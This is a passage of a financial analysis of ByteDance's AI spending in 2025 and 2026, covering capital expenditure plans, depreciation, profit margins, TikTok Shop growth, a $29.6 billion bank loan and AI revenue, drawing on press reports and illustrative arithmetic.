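*ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, by Zhang and Xing, attributes the 150 billion yuan figure to a December 2025 Financial Times report that cited two people familiar with the matter. The figure is for spending in 2025 rather than planned spending, although the year had a week left. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Business Recorder's *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (2025).

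Total capital expenditure was probably somewhat higher, between $23 billion and $35 billion. Bloomberg described $70 billion as more than double the 2025 amount, which puts that amount below $35 billion. If it had been less than $23 billion, Bloomberg would probably have written "more than triple". The extra spending could have gone on offices, warehouses and ordinary servers, or on AI purchases that the Financial Times' sources didn't count.

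Chips were probably ByteDance's largest AI infrastructure expense in 2025. The company spent an estimated 85 billion yuan ($12 billion) on Nvidia's AI chips that year, according to DigiBangla Tech's *ByteDance Plans $14.3bn AI Chip Investment in 2026* (2026), which repeats reporting by Reuters and the South China Morning Post. That would be 57% of its total AI infrastructure spending.

The estimate is a little suspicious because the Financial Times gave the same number, 85 billion yuan, for a different year, as its figure for the 2026 AI processor budget, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). Both could be right, since 85 billion is a believable share of either year's total, but somebody may have attached the number to the wrong year. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*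 also attributes the 2026 budget to ByteDance itself, while the other accounts credit unnamed people.

On top of the 150 billion yuan, ByteDance spends billions of dollars leasing data centres abroad, where it can legally use Nvidia's most advanced chips to train models and serve customers outside China. Companies typically treat such leases as operating costs rather than capital expenditure, according to Invezz's *TikTok owner plans $23B investment in AI capex* (2025).

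The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in the autumn of 2026 that ByteDance also rents most of the data-centre capacity it uses in China, which is about a fifth of the country's total, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). China has more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, so ByteDance's share is roughly 5 gigawatts. If ByteDance also rented most of its data centres in 2025, its capital expenditure that year went largely on the equipment inside them.

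The reports contain much less detail on staff and marketing costs. Lv's source gave no amount for research and development, and the capital expenditure figures don't include researchers' pay or the promotion of Doubao. ByteDance's total AI spending in 2025 was therefore more than $21 billion, but any estimate of the difference would be a guess.

### The plans for 2026

ByteDance's first reported spending plan for 2026 was only slightly larger than what it had just spent. Within five months the plan had grown by a quarter, and by the end of May the company was discussing more than twice the increased amount.

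*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported the early May increase, citing two people familiar with the matter. The later figures come from Bloomberg's sources. 凤凰网 relayed Bloomberg's August report to Chinese readers in *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). The most recent mention is in *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026), a short news item on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

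| Date of report | Planned spending | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | 160bn yuan ($23bn) | Preliminary plan for 2026 | Zhang and Xing, from the Financial Times |
| 9 May 2026 | More than 200bn yuan ($30bn) | Raised plan for 2026 | Feng |
| 27 May 2026 | Up to $70bn | Under discussion for 2026 | Bloomberg |
| 19 August 2026 | $70bn, then $100bn in 2027 | Under consideration for 2026; discussed for 2027 if conditions stay good | 凤凰网, from Bloomberg |
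| 12 November 2026 | Up to $70bn | Part of the core of the AI strategy, no year given | 金融界 |

None of these figures is an amount ByteDance has spent. Even the November item describes a plan to spend up to $70 billion. That amount might cover more than one year, though it is most likely the figure that Bloomberg reported in May.

One of Feng's sources attributed the first budget increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips, so part of the increase reflected higher prices. For example, if memory prices made each server 20% more expensive, a 25% larger budget would buy only about 4% more servers.

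The jump from $30 billion to $70 billion in less than three weeks is harder to explain. The Financial Times' sources had said spending could rise significantly if ByteDance gained free access to Nvidia's H200 chips, but in early May Beijing still hadn't allowed Chinese companies to import them. ByteDance was instead spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips.

The two figures may cover different spending. ByteDance is also building abroad, including a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. If Feng's sources left these projects out, adding them brings their figure to about $56 billion. But a project as large as the Thai one would normally take several years, so only part of its cost would fall in 2026. The simpler explanation is that Feng's sources described a budget,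 while Bloomberg's described the top of a range that managers were still arguing about.

ByteDance seems to expect heavy spending for years. According to 金融界, Zhang Yiming told the AI teams that the company could compete at the frontier with Anthropic and OpenAI, but not before 2029 or 2030. He also said the company's Seed language models were trained on several orders of magnitude less data than leading rivals' models. ByteDance may have to spend heavily on data as well as chips to close that gap.

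Even $70 billion would be modest by American standards. 凤凰网 reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. One of ByteDance's investors told the Financial Times that the company's advantage is being unlisted, which gives it more freedom to invest aggressively.

### When servers become a cost

Suppose ByteDance buys $20 billion of servers on 1 October and writes them off evenly over five years. Depreciation is $4 billion a year, but only three months of the first year remain, so that year's profit falls by $1 billion. The next year's profit falls by $4 billion, even if the company buys nothing more. The company may already have paid the whole $20 billion in cash.

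The same calculation can be applied to the $21.3 billion of AI infrastructure that ByteDance actually bought. If it bought the equipment evenly through 2025, the equipment was in use for half the year on average, and depreciation came to about $2.1 billion. If it bought everything evenly between July and December, depreciation was only about $1.1 billion. Buying later in the year reduces that year's profit less, which weakens the explanation given by the April sources, who blamed spending in the third and fourth quarters.

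The table assumes even purchases through each year and a life of five years.

| Purchases | Charge in 2025 | Charge in 2026 | Charge in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.3bn in 2025 | $2.1bn | $4.3bn | $4.3bn |
| $30bn in 2026 | | $3bn | $6bn |
| or $70bn in 2026 | | $7bn | $14bn |

If ByteDance spends $70 billion in 2026, depreciation on two years of purchases will reach about $18 billion in 2027. Another $100 billion of purchases in 2027 would add $10 billion to that year's depreciation. Most of the cost of the current expansion has therefore not yet been deducted from profit.

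The real depreciation charge could differ. ByteDance hasn't published the life it assumes for its servers, and AI chips may become outdated in less than five years. If it assumes three years, the 2025 charge on that year's purchases would be about $3.6 billion. Servers bought in 2024 also cost more in 2025 than in 2024, because they were depreciated for the full year. This added about $1 billion if ByteDance bought half as much AI equipment in 2024 as in 2025.

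Delays in bringing equipment into use, by contrast, postpone its effect on profit. Under IAS 16, the international standard for property and equipment, depreciation starts once an asset is in place and ready to use. If chips sit in a warehouse while builders finish a data centre, the company has paid for them, but they don't yet add to depreciation. A company that buys a large stock of chips because it fears new export controls could therefore spend billions with almost no immediate effect on profit.

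A write-off would bring the cost forward, because ByteDance would have to deduct the loss at once if it decided that some of its chips had lost much of their value. None of the April reports mentioned one, and even writing off the full $21.3 billion would not produce the reported fall in profit. If profit had first grown in line with revenue, from $33 billion to $42.6 billion, the write-off would have left about $21 billion. That is a fall of 35%, half of what the April sources reported.

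### Costs that reduce profit at once

Other AI spending reaches profit in the year when ByteDance uses what it pays for:

- Salaries and cash bonuses count as the staff do the work. International standards require companies to treat research as a cost straight away. They make companies spread some development costs over later years, but only once a project meets strict tests, such as showing that the product will work and will probably earn money.

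- Rented computing counts as ByteDance uses it. Under IFRS 16, the standard for leases, a company may have to record a long lease as an asset and then deduct depreciation and interest. The name of the cost changes, but it still starts to reduce profit when the lease begins.

- Running costs include electricity, cooling, repairs and network connections.

- Marketing, including any advertising for Doubao on other companies' sites, counts as the campaigns run. Advertising on Douyin costs ByteDance little cash, although it takes up space that the company could have sold.

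In October 2025, ByteDance's models processed more than 30 trillion tokens a day, compared with Google's 43 trillion, Zhang and Xing reported. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If processing a million tokens cost 10 cents, a figure used only for illustration, ByteDance's running costs would be roughly $3 million a day, or about $550 million over six months. Some of that is depreciation and rent already counted above, and Volcano Engine's customers pay for part of the use.

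### Whether AI alone could have cut profit by 70%

If ByteDance's costs had grown at the same rate as its revenue, its 2025 profit would have been about $42.6 billion. A 70% fall from 2024's $33 billion would leave $9.9 billion. For extra AI spending to explain the whole difference, it would have had to reduce profit by about $32.7 billion. Depreciation on the year's purchases accounts for only about $2 billion of that. The other $31 billion or so would have had to come from costs deducted from profit immediately, nearly all of them in the second half of the year.

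An extra $10 billion of spending between July and December is hard to account for. It would pay 10,000 researchers $1 million each for six months' work. It would also rent more than 1.1 million advanced chips day and night for those six months, at $2 an hour each. That is nearly twice as many chips as ByteDance could have bought with 85 billion yuan at $20,000 each, the price it expected to pay for the H200. If the money went on promotion, it would come to about $100 for each of Doubao's 100 million users, a figure from SiliconANGLE that may be considerably too low.

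Even all three together, with depreciation, would come to $32 billion. ByteDance surely spent more on each in 2025 than in 2024, but rivals, landlords and advertising agencies would have noticed amounts that large. They would also far exceed the "billions of dollars" that the Financial Times' sources mentioned for overseas leases.

AI spending alone almost certainly didn't produce the 70% fall in profit, even though the fall probably starts from a 2024 profit lower than $33 billion. If that profit was $20 billion, 29% growth would have raised it to $25.8 billion, while a 70% fall would have left $6 billion, so AI would have had to cost an extra $20 billion. That is more plausible than the extra cost implied by a $33 billion profit, but it would still require at least $18 billion of immediate costs in about six months.

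But the April sources were probably right that costs rose in the second half. According to the figures 董 relayed, ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion to $22 billion in each half of 2025. Its net margin fell from 22% to 24% in the first half, on revenue of about $92 billion, to between 18.5% and 20% in the second, on about $108 billion.

If the second half had kept the first half's margin, ByteDance would have earned roughly $2 billion to $6 billion more. AI spending probably explains much of this gap, but not necessarily all of it. Li Liang also blamed slower e-commerce growth at Douyin, and the autumn shopping festivals may raise marketing costs every year. The estimate is sensitive to rounding in the leaked figures, but a few billion dollars fits what is known about AI spending far better than $31 billion does.

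### How much of the growth went on costs

According to The Information's figures, revenue rose by about $45 billion over the whole year and net profit by about $9 billion, so total costs, including tax, rose by about $36 billion. The table compares this with a 70% fall in the $33 billion profit.

| | 2024 | 2025, The Information | 2025, after a 70% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $155bn | $200bn | $200bn |
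| Net profit | $33bn | $42bn | $9.9bn |
| All costs | $122bn | $158bn | $190bn |
| Rise in costs | | $36bn | $68bn |
| Rise in costs per added dollar of revenue | | $0.80 | $1.51 |

According to The Information's figures, costs rose by 80 cents for each dollar of added revenue, leaving 20 cents as profit. That is close to the 2024 ratio, when costs equaled 79 cents per dollar of total revenue. If profit instead fell by 70%, costs rose by the full $45 billion of added revenue plus another $23 billion, the amount by which profit fell.

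AI accounts for an unknown part of the $36 billion increase in costs. Much of the rest comes from costs that rise with sales, such as live-stream performers' share of gifts, payment fees, delivery and tax. If all costs had risen by 29%, as revenue did, the increase would have been $35.4 billion. The difference of about $0.6 billion is too small to be significant, given how rounded the figures are.

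The cost of AI may have risen by more than $0.6 billion from 2024. In a growing internet company, many costs rise more slowly than revenue, because an app with twice as many advertisers doesn't need twice as many engineers. This happened at TikTok's UK company in 2025. If something similar happened across the group, the rest of the business became more profitable and the extra profit was spent on AI.

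The estimate of how much AI costs rose depends on how fast other costs grew. If other costs rose by 25%, they added $30.5 billion, leaving $5.5 billion for AI. A 20% rise would leave about $12 billion, and a 15% rise nearly $18 billion. These calculations treat all $122 billion of 2024 costs as ordinary costs, although some of that was already AI spending. An increase in AI costs of between $5 billion and $12 billion seems most likely, which would cover the added depreciation, several billion dollars of rented computing and a large rise in researchers' pay.

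Revenue growth covered the AI costs deducted from 2025 profit, but the margin improved little, less than might be expected with revenue up 29%. Assuming other costs rose by 20%, profit would have been almost $54 billion before any extra tax if AI costs had not risen, and the net margin would have been 27% instead of 21%.

### Profit and cash

On The Information's figures, ByteDance's $21 billion of AI infrastructure spending equalled half its 2025 net profit. If total capital expenditure was close to Bloomberg's upper limit of $35 billion, it equalled more than 80% of that profit. If ByteDance had earned only $9.9 billion, the AI infrastructure alone would have cost more than twice its profit.

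The amounts for 2026 are much larger. A profit of $42 billion would more than cover the $30 billion plan that Feng reported, but only 60% of $70 billion. ByteDance also has its 2026 profit and any cash it had already saved, and it borrowed $29.6 billion from banks in September 2026, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026).

Subtracting capital expenditure from net profit understates the cash left over, because profit already includes a deduction for earlier purchases. Suppose ByteDance earned $42 billion after deducting an illustrative $8 billion of depreciation on all its equipment. It didn't pay out that $8 billion in 2025, so the business brought in about $50 billion in cash. After $21 billion of AI purchases, $29 billion is left, compared with the $21 billion you get by subtracting those purchases from profit.

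Other payments, such as buying back employees' shares or repaying the principal of a loan, normally don't reduce profit. The $42 billion probably leaves out option costs. If so, it may be closer to the cash the business earned, but the later buybacks still have to come out of that cash.

Payment dates also affect how much cash ByteDance has in a given year. A supplier may demand a deposit months before it delivers scarce chips, or let ByteDance pay for December's servers in February. Advertisers that pay in advance give ByteDance cash before it earns the revenue. If purchases total $20 billion or more, delaying a tenth of the payments until the next year shifts at least $2 billion of cash without changing the year's profit.

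## Whether growth kept up with spending in 2026

In the first half of 2026, ByteDance's costs rose by slightly more than its revenue, so revenue growth no longer covered the added spending. That supports the third reading of the 2025 results, except that the profit margin had already begun to fall in the second half of 2025. TikTok kept growing very quickly, but it isn't clear how much profit it makes, and ByteDance's AI products still earn far less than they cost.

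### The first half of 2026

The Information's sources put first-half revenue at $120 billion, up about 30%, and net profit at $20 billion, down by a single-digit percentage. ByteDance's revenue rose by about $28 billion from a year earlier, while its costs, including tax, rose by $28 billion to $30 billion.

The table puts these results next to earlier ones from the same outlet. 凤凰网 relayed the margins for 2023 and 2024, and the last column compares each period with the one a year before.

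| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Net margin | Rise in costs per added dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $120bn | $31bn | 26% | |
| 2024 | $155bn | $33bn | 21% | $0.94 |
| 2025 | $200bn | $42bn | 21% | $0.80 |
| First half of 2025 | $92bn | $20bn–$22bn | 22%–24% | |
| Second half of 2025 | $108bn | $20bn–$22bn | 18.5%–20% | |
| First half of 2026 | $120bn | $20bn | 16.7% | $1.01–$1.07 |

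The half-year figures show a margin decline that began in mid-2025, although the annual margins make the year look stable. Li Liang also admitted that operating margin fell in the second half, according to The Standard. The margin in the first half of 2026 was at least five percentage points lower than in the first half of 2025. Autumn shopping festivals can't explain that drop, though they may lower the margin every year.

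Factors other than AI spending can also lower ByteDance's margin, which fell by five points in 2024, before the large chip purchases of 2025.

If ByteDance had kept its margin from the first half of 2025, growth would have added $6 billion to $7 billion to its profit. Higher costs offset that gain and reduced profit by up to a further $2 billion. The Information attributed the higher costs to AI investment, and depreciation can explain part of the increase. If servers last five years and ByteDance buys them evenly through the year, half-year depreciation on AI equipment bought since January 2025 rose from about $0.5 billion to between $2.9 billion and $3.9 billion. The range assumes that ByteDance bought equipment in 2026 at an annual rate of $30 billion to $70 billion.

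That leaves several billion dollars for other costs, such as rented computing, staff and marketing. Part of that is the more than $1 billion a year ByteDance has been paying to use models from OpenAI, a competitor, through Microsoft's cloud, according to Dina. The Information's profit figures probably leave out option costs, so they may not account for everything ByteDance pays its AI researchers.

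Tencent and Alibaba are also spending heavily on AI. 虎嗅网 expects each to have capital expenditure of more than 200 billion yuan a year, but it puts Tencent's net margin in the first half at about 28% and Alibaba's at about 7%. A company's margin evidently depends a great deal on its other businesses, even when it spends heavily on AI.

### What the second half would have to bring

By early December 2026, no third-quarter figures for ByteDance had become public. Full-year profit could still match 2025's $42 billion because the company is now so much larger. If revenue grows by 30% again, it will reach about $140 billion in the second half. ByteDance would then need a second-half profit of $22 billion, a margin of 15.7%, which is one percentage point lower than in the first half.

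Depreciation will make even that margin harder to reach. On the same assumptions, depreciation on AI equipment will be $1.5 billion higher in the second half of 2026 than in the first if ByteDance spends $30 billion that year, and $3.5 billion higher if it spends $70 billion. If nothing else changes, profit for the year will be about $42 billion at the lower level of spending and $40 billion at the higher.

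ByteDance's 2026 profit will most likely be close to its 2025 profit, on revenue about $60 billion higher. Slower sales in China or a large legal cost would reduce that profit.

### Growth in China and abroad

The essay on 虎嗅网 estimates that revenue in the first half grew by less than 20% in China and perhaps by more than 40% abroad. These estimates are too low to produce total growth of 30%. If China supplied 70% of revenue a year earlier and revenue there grew by 20%, it added 14 percentage points to total growth. The other 30% had to add the remaining 16 points, so overseas revenue would have had to grow by about 53%. If revenue in China grew by less than 20%, overseas revenue would have had to grow even faster.

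Growth of 53% would have raised the overseas share of revenue to about 35%. 董 relayed only that the share was above 30%, which would be true but an odd way to describe 35%.

Exchange rates could explain the mismatch. If the yuan was on average 4% stronger against the dollar than a year earlier, growth of 20% in yuan would have been nearly 25% in dollars. Overseas revenue would then have needed to grow by only 42%, to about 33% of the total. These figures fit both the essay and The Information's report, although the essay doesn't mention currencies.

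But Chinese growth may have been well below 20% in yuan. According to the same essay, growth in Douyin's e-commerce GMV slowed from nearly 30% in 2025 to about 15% in the first half of 2026, and growth in local services slowed from 50% to an estimated 30%. Both businesses recently cut their targets for the year.

If advertising made up two-thirds of domestic revenue, e-commerce 27% and local services 6%, and revenue from the last two grew in line with GMV, those two would add about 6 points to domestic growth. Advertising would then have to grow by 21% for domestic revenue to grow by 20%, but the essay describes advertising as slowing too. If advertising grew by 14%, domestic revenue grew by about 15% in yuan, or 20% in dollars because the yuan strengthened. That again implies overseas growth of 53%.

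Overseas revenue probably grew by 40% to 55%. It rose by about $12 billion to $15 billion, compared with $13 billion to $16 billion in China. China added slightly more revenue than overseas markets in 2025, but by the first half of 2026 the two were adding roughly the same amount.

Douyin still grew faster than its Chinese rivals. 虎嗅网 puts first-half revenue growth at Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and the shopping company PDD at around 10%. It also reports that ByteDance's apps take up 40% of the time people in China spend on the 50 most popular apps, compared with 29% for Tencent's. ByteDance's share is already so large that Douyin can't easily find more viewing time to sell, so it has to earn more from each hour.

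### TikTok Shop in 2026

TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) credits advertising and e-commerce abroad with a major boost to revenue. Momentum Works and Tabcut estimate that TikTok Shop's gross merchandise value rose 92% in the first half, to $50.3 billion. 倪 (2026) reports this estimate in *TikTok Shop进入"专业者红利"时代 全链路操盘能力成核心门槛*, an article that also promotes paid courses for sellers.

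The summary above the essay on 虎嗅网 gives a growth rate of 70% for the same period. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the essay itself gives 70% as the growth in 2025.

The regional figures below come from the same two research firms. *틱톡숍 연매출 1000억달러 돌파 전망* (김, 2026) reported the American figure, and *TikTok Shop's $34.7bn Southeast Asia Sales Highlight Limits Of Payments Revenue* (Wong, 2026) reported the South-East Asian one. The last row is the rest of the total.

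| | GMV, first half of 2025 | GMV, first half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | $19.2bn | $34.7bn | 81% |
| United States | $5.8bn | $11.8bn | 103% |
| Everywhere else | $1.2bn | $3.8bn | about 220% |
| Total | $26.2bn | $50.3bn | 92% |

The United States passed Indonesia, where sales were $10.8 billion, to become the shop's largest market. 倪 says Thailand has also overtaken Indonesia, but 김 puts Thai sales at only $9.2 billion for the half-year. Thailand may have moved ahead in a more recent month.

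At a take rate of 15%, including sellers' advertising, the added $24.1 billion of GMV would bring in $3.6 billion of revenue. That is between a quarter and a third of overseas growth, much as in 2025. The take rate has probably risen, since the EU commission went up to 9% in January 2026 and sellers in Thailand paid the new fee for the whole six months. If the rate rose from 12% to 15%, the shop also earned about $0.8 billion more on its existing sales. Its share of overseas growth would then be between 30% and 38%, so most of the growth still came from other advertising and live-stream gifts.

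Momentum Works forecasts GMV of about $123.5 billion for 2026, according to 김, almost double the $64.3 billion of 2025. To reach that, the shop would have to sell $73 billion of goods in the second half, 92% more than a year earlier, with no slowdown in growth.

TikTok Shop's latest American figures show no sign of a slowdown. Drawing on TikTok's announcement, Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok Shop drove more than $1B in early holiday sales*, reported that the number of purchases rose by more than 85% from Black Friday to Cyber Monday and that more than 10 million people bought something. TikTok said that creators drove more than $1 billion of sales. TikTok (2025) reported total sales of more than $500 million for the same four days a year earlier.

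The two amounts suggest that sales at least doubled, but TikTok described them differently, and the second may exclude sales made without a creator. If purchases rose by 85%, an 8% increase in the average order would have been enough to double sales.

### How much TikTok's growth can pay for

ByteDance has never published TikTok's profit. Its UK company made its first operating profit in 2025, when about 32 cents of each added dollar of revenue became operating profit. If the same was true outside China as a whole, overseas growth added $4 billion to $5 billion to operating profit in the first half of 2026. That would pay for a good part of the rise in AI costs, but probably not all of it.

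The result may have been lower, because several of TikTok's costs are rising. According to Yang, ByteDance told shareholders to expect additional compliance costs in 2026 as well as higher spending on technology. EqualOcean, a research company that covers Chinese business, attributes short-term pressure on profit to American data security and AI spending.

The American costs come from the settlement that let TikTok stay in the country. On 22 January 2026, TikTok and the American authorities closed a deal to set up TikTok US Data Security Joint Venture, with investors from the United States and allied countries, Contrary Research reported. ByteDance sold 80% of this data-security business but kept the part that earns the revenue, so the 30% growth in the first half doesn't have to be adjusted for the deal.

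The deal could still lower the margin. Suppose TikTok earns $100 in the United States and used to spend $8 on protecting data there. If it now pays the joint venture $9 for the same work, its costs rise by $1 while its revenue stays the same. ByteDance would get back 20 cents of that dollar through its remaining fifth of the venture. These amounts are illustrative because the price of such services isn't public. Moving data and checking software under outside supervision would also cost extra, at least at first.

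After the settlement, TikTok is trying to sell more in the United States and has started a programme to bring established brands to its shop, according to 董. Those brands can choose among many marketplaces, so TikTok may have to offer them lower fees or pay for discounts.

TikTok Shop is still competing with Shopee in South-East Asia. *TikTok Shop is coming for Shopee's e-commerce crown* (Sajeev, 2026) reports that TikTok Shop overtook Shopee by 3% in Thailand in the second quarter of 2026. Toni Ruotanen of the marketing firm Havas told Sajeev that the same could happen in Vietnam within six to nine months. Overtaking Shopee in Singapore looks much harder, because Shopee held 52% of the market there in 2025.

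Thailand may be an unusually easy market for TikTok. Beauty, personal care and wellness products make up about 30% of online sales there, the largest share of any category in Sajeev's article, and they suit short videos in which creators show how a product works. To win shoppers who want a phone charger or a bag of rice, TikTok may have to compete on price and delivery, which would reduce its profit on each sale.

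TikTok Shop is also due to launch a separate shopping app. Inside TikTok, the shop gets its visitors free, because people are already there to watch videos. A new app would need advertising and vouchers to persuade people to download it and come back.

Higher sales don't automatically bring in payment fees either. Wong points out that Indonesia's national QR-code payment system, QRIS, charges merchants nothing, so TikTok can't assume it will earn a percentage of those payments.

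A European fine could cost more than any of these. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok under it in February 2024. On revenue of $200 billion, the maximum fine would be $12 billion. Regulators seldom fine companies that much, but even a fine of 1% would be $2 billion, as much as the largest fall in first-half profit consistent with The Information's report.

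### The bank loan

ByteDance was also finalising a bank loan to fund its AI ambitions, a source close to the company told Caixin (*ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions*, 2026). ByteDance told the lenders that the money was for general corporate purposes, but Outlook Business, citing a Reuters report, also says it is mainly for AI (*ByteDance secures $29.6 bn loan from nearly 30 banks for AI expansion*).

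The loan's terms suggest the banks aren't worried about ByteDance's profit. The company first asked for $20 billion and received orders for more than $30 billion, according to Dina. In 2024 it borrowed $10.8 billion. The new loan is unsecured, so the banks have no claim on particular assets if ByteDance fails to pay. Even so, it will pay only 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for dollar loans, compared with 0.85 points on its previous offshore loan.

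The interest is affordable too. If the benchmark rate were 4%, ByteDance would pay about $1.4 billion a year on the full amount, or roughly 3% of its 2025 profit. This interest did not affect the first half of 2026, because the banks were still finalizing the loan in September.

Dina argues that ByteDance couldn't pay for both training its largest model and expanding its data centres in Inner Mongolia from operating cash flow alone. That is doubtful, since ByteDance earned $42 billion in 2025, and one source cited by Outlook Business said the loan was for projects outside China. ByteDance has agreed to buy computing capacity from several data centres being developed in South-East Asia.

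A simpler explanation is that ByteDance probably earns most of its profit in China, in yuan, and the Chinese government restricts how much money companies can move abroad. A dollar loan lets it build overseas without waiting for TikTok to earn enough. Chinese banks supply more than 60% of the money.

The loan is therefore weak evidence that growth has fallen short. It lets ByteDance spend more than it earns abroad, but the company has to repay it after three years, or five if it chooses to extend.

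### Revenue from AI

AI products bring in some money, though not much yet. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts ByteDance's AI revenue at $4 billion a year, including cloud computing and related business. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn an estimated $105 billion. The article doesn't name the source of its estimates, and the ByteDance figure may be low, since 虎嗅网 ranks ByteDance's cloud business second only to Alibaba's.

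If the estimate is right, AI and cloud services supplied about $2 billion of the $120 billion in first-half revenue, less than 2%. Depreciation alone on the AI equipment ByteDance bought in 2025 would be about $4.3 billion in 2026, slightly more than a full year of AI and cloud revenue at that rate. Staff, electricity and rented data centres are additional costs.

Subscriptions could eventually help revenue keep up with spending, but Doubao Work launched too late to add much in the first half. At an illustrative price of $10 a month, it would need more than 8 million subscribers to earn $1 billion a year. ByteDance also hopes that Seedance will attract customers to its cloud, but generating each video takes a lot of computing, so running costs would use up part of any new revenue.

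The $4 billion a year that ByteDance's AI and cloud services are thought to bring in now excludes what AI contributes to its older businesses. TikTok, Douyin and Doubao share infrastructure for AI, advertising and recommendations, according to Contrary Research. If better models help Douyin choose which advertisement to show, the benefit appears as advertising revenue. A 2% gain on ByteDance's 2025 revenue would also be worth $4 billion a year.
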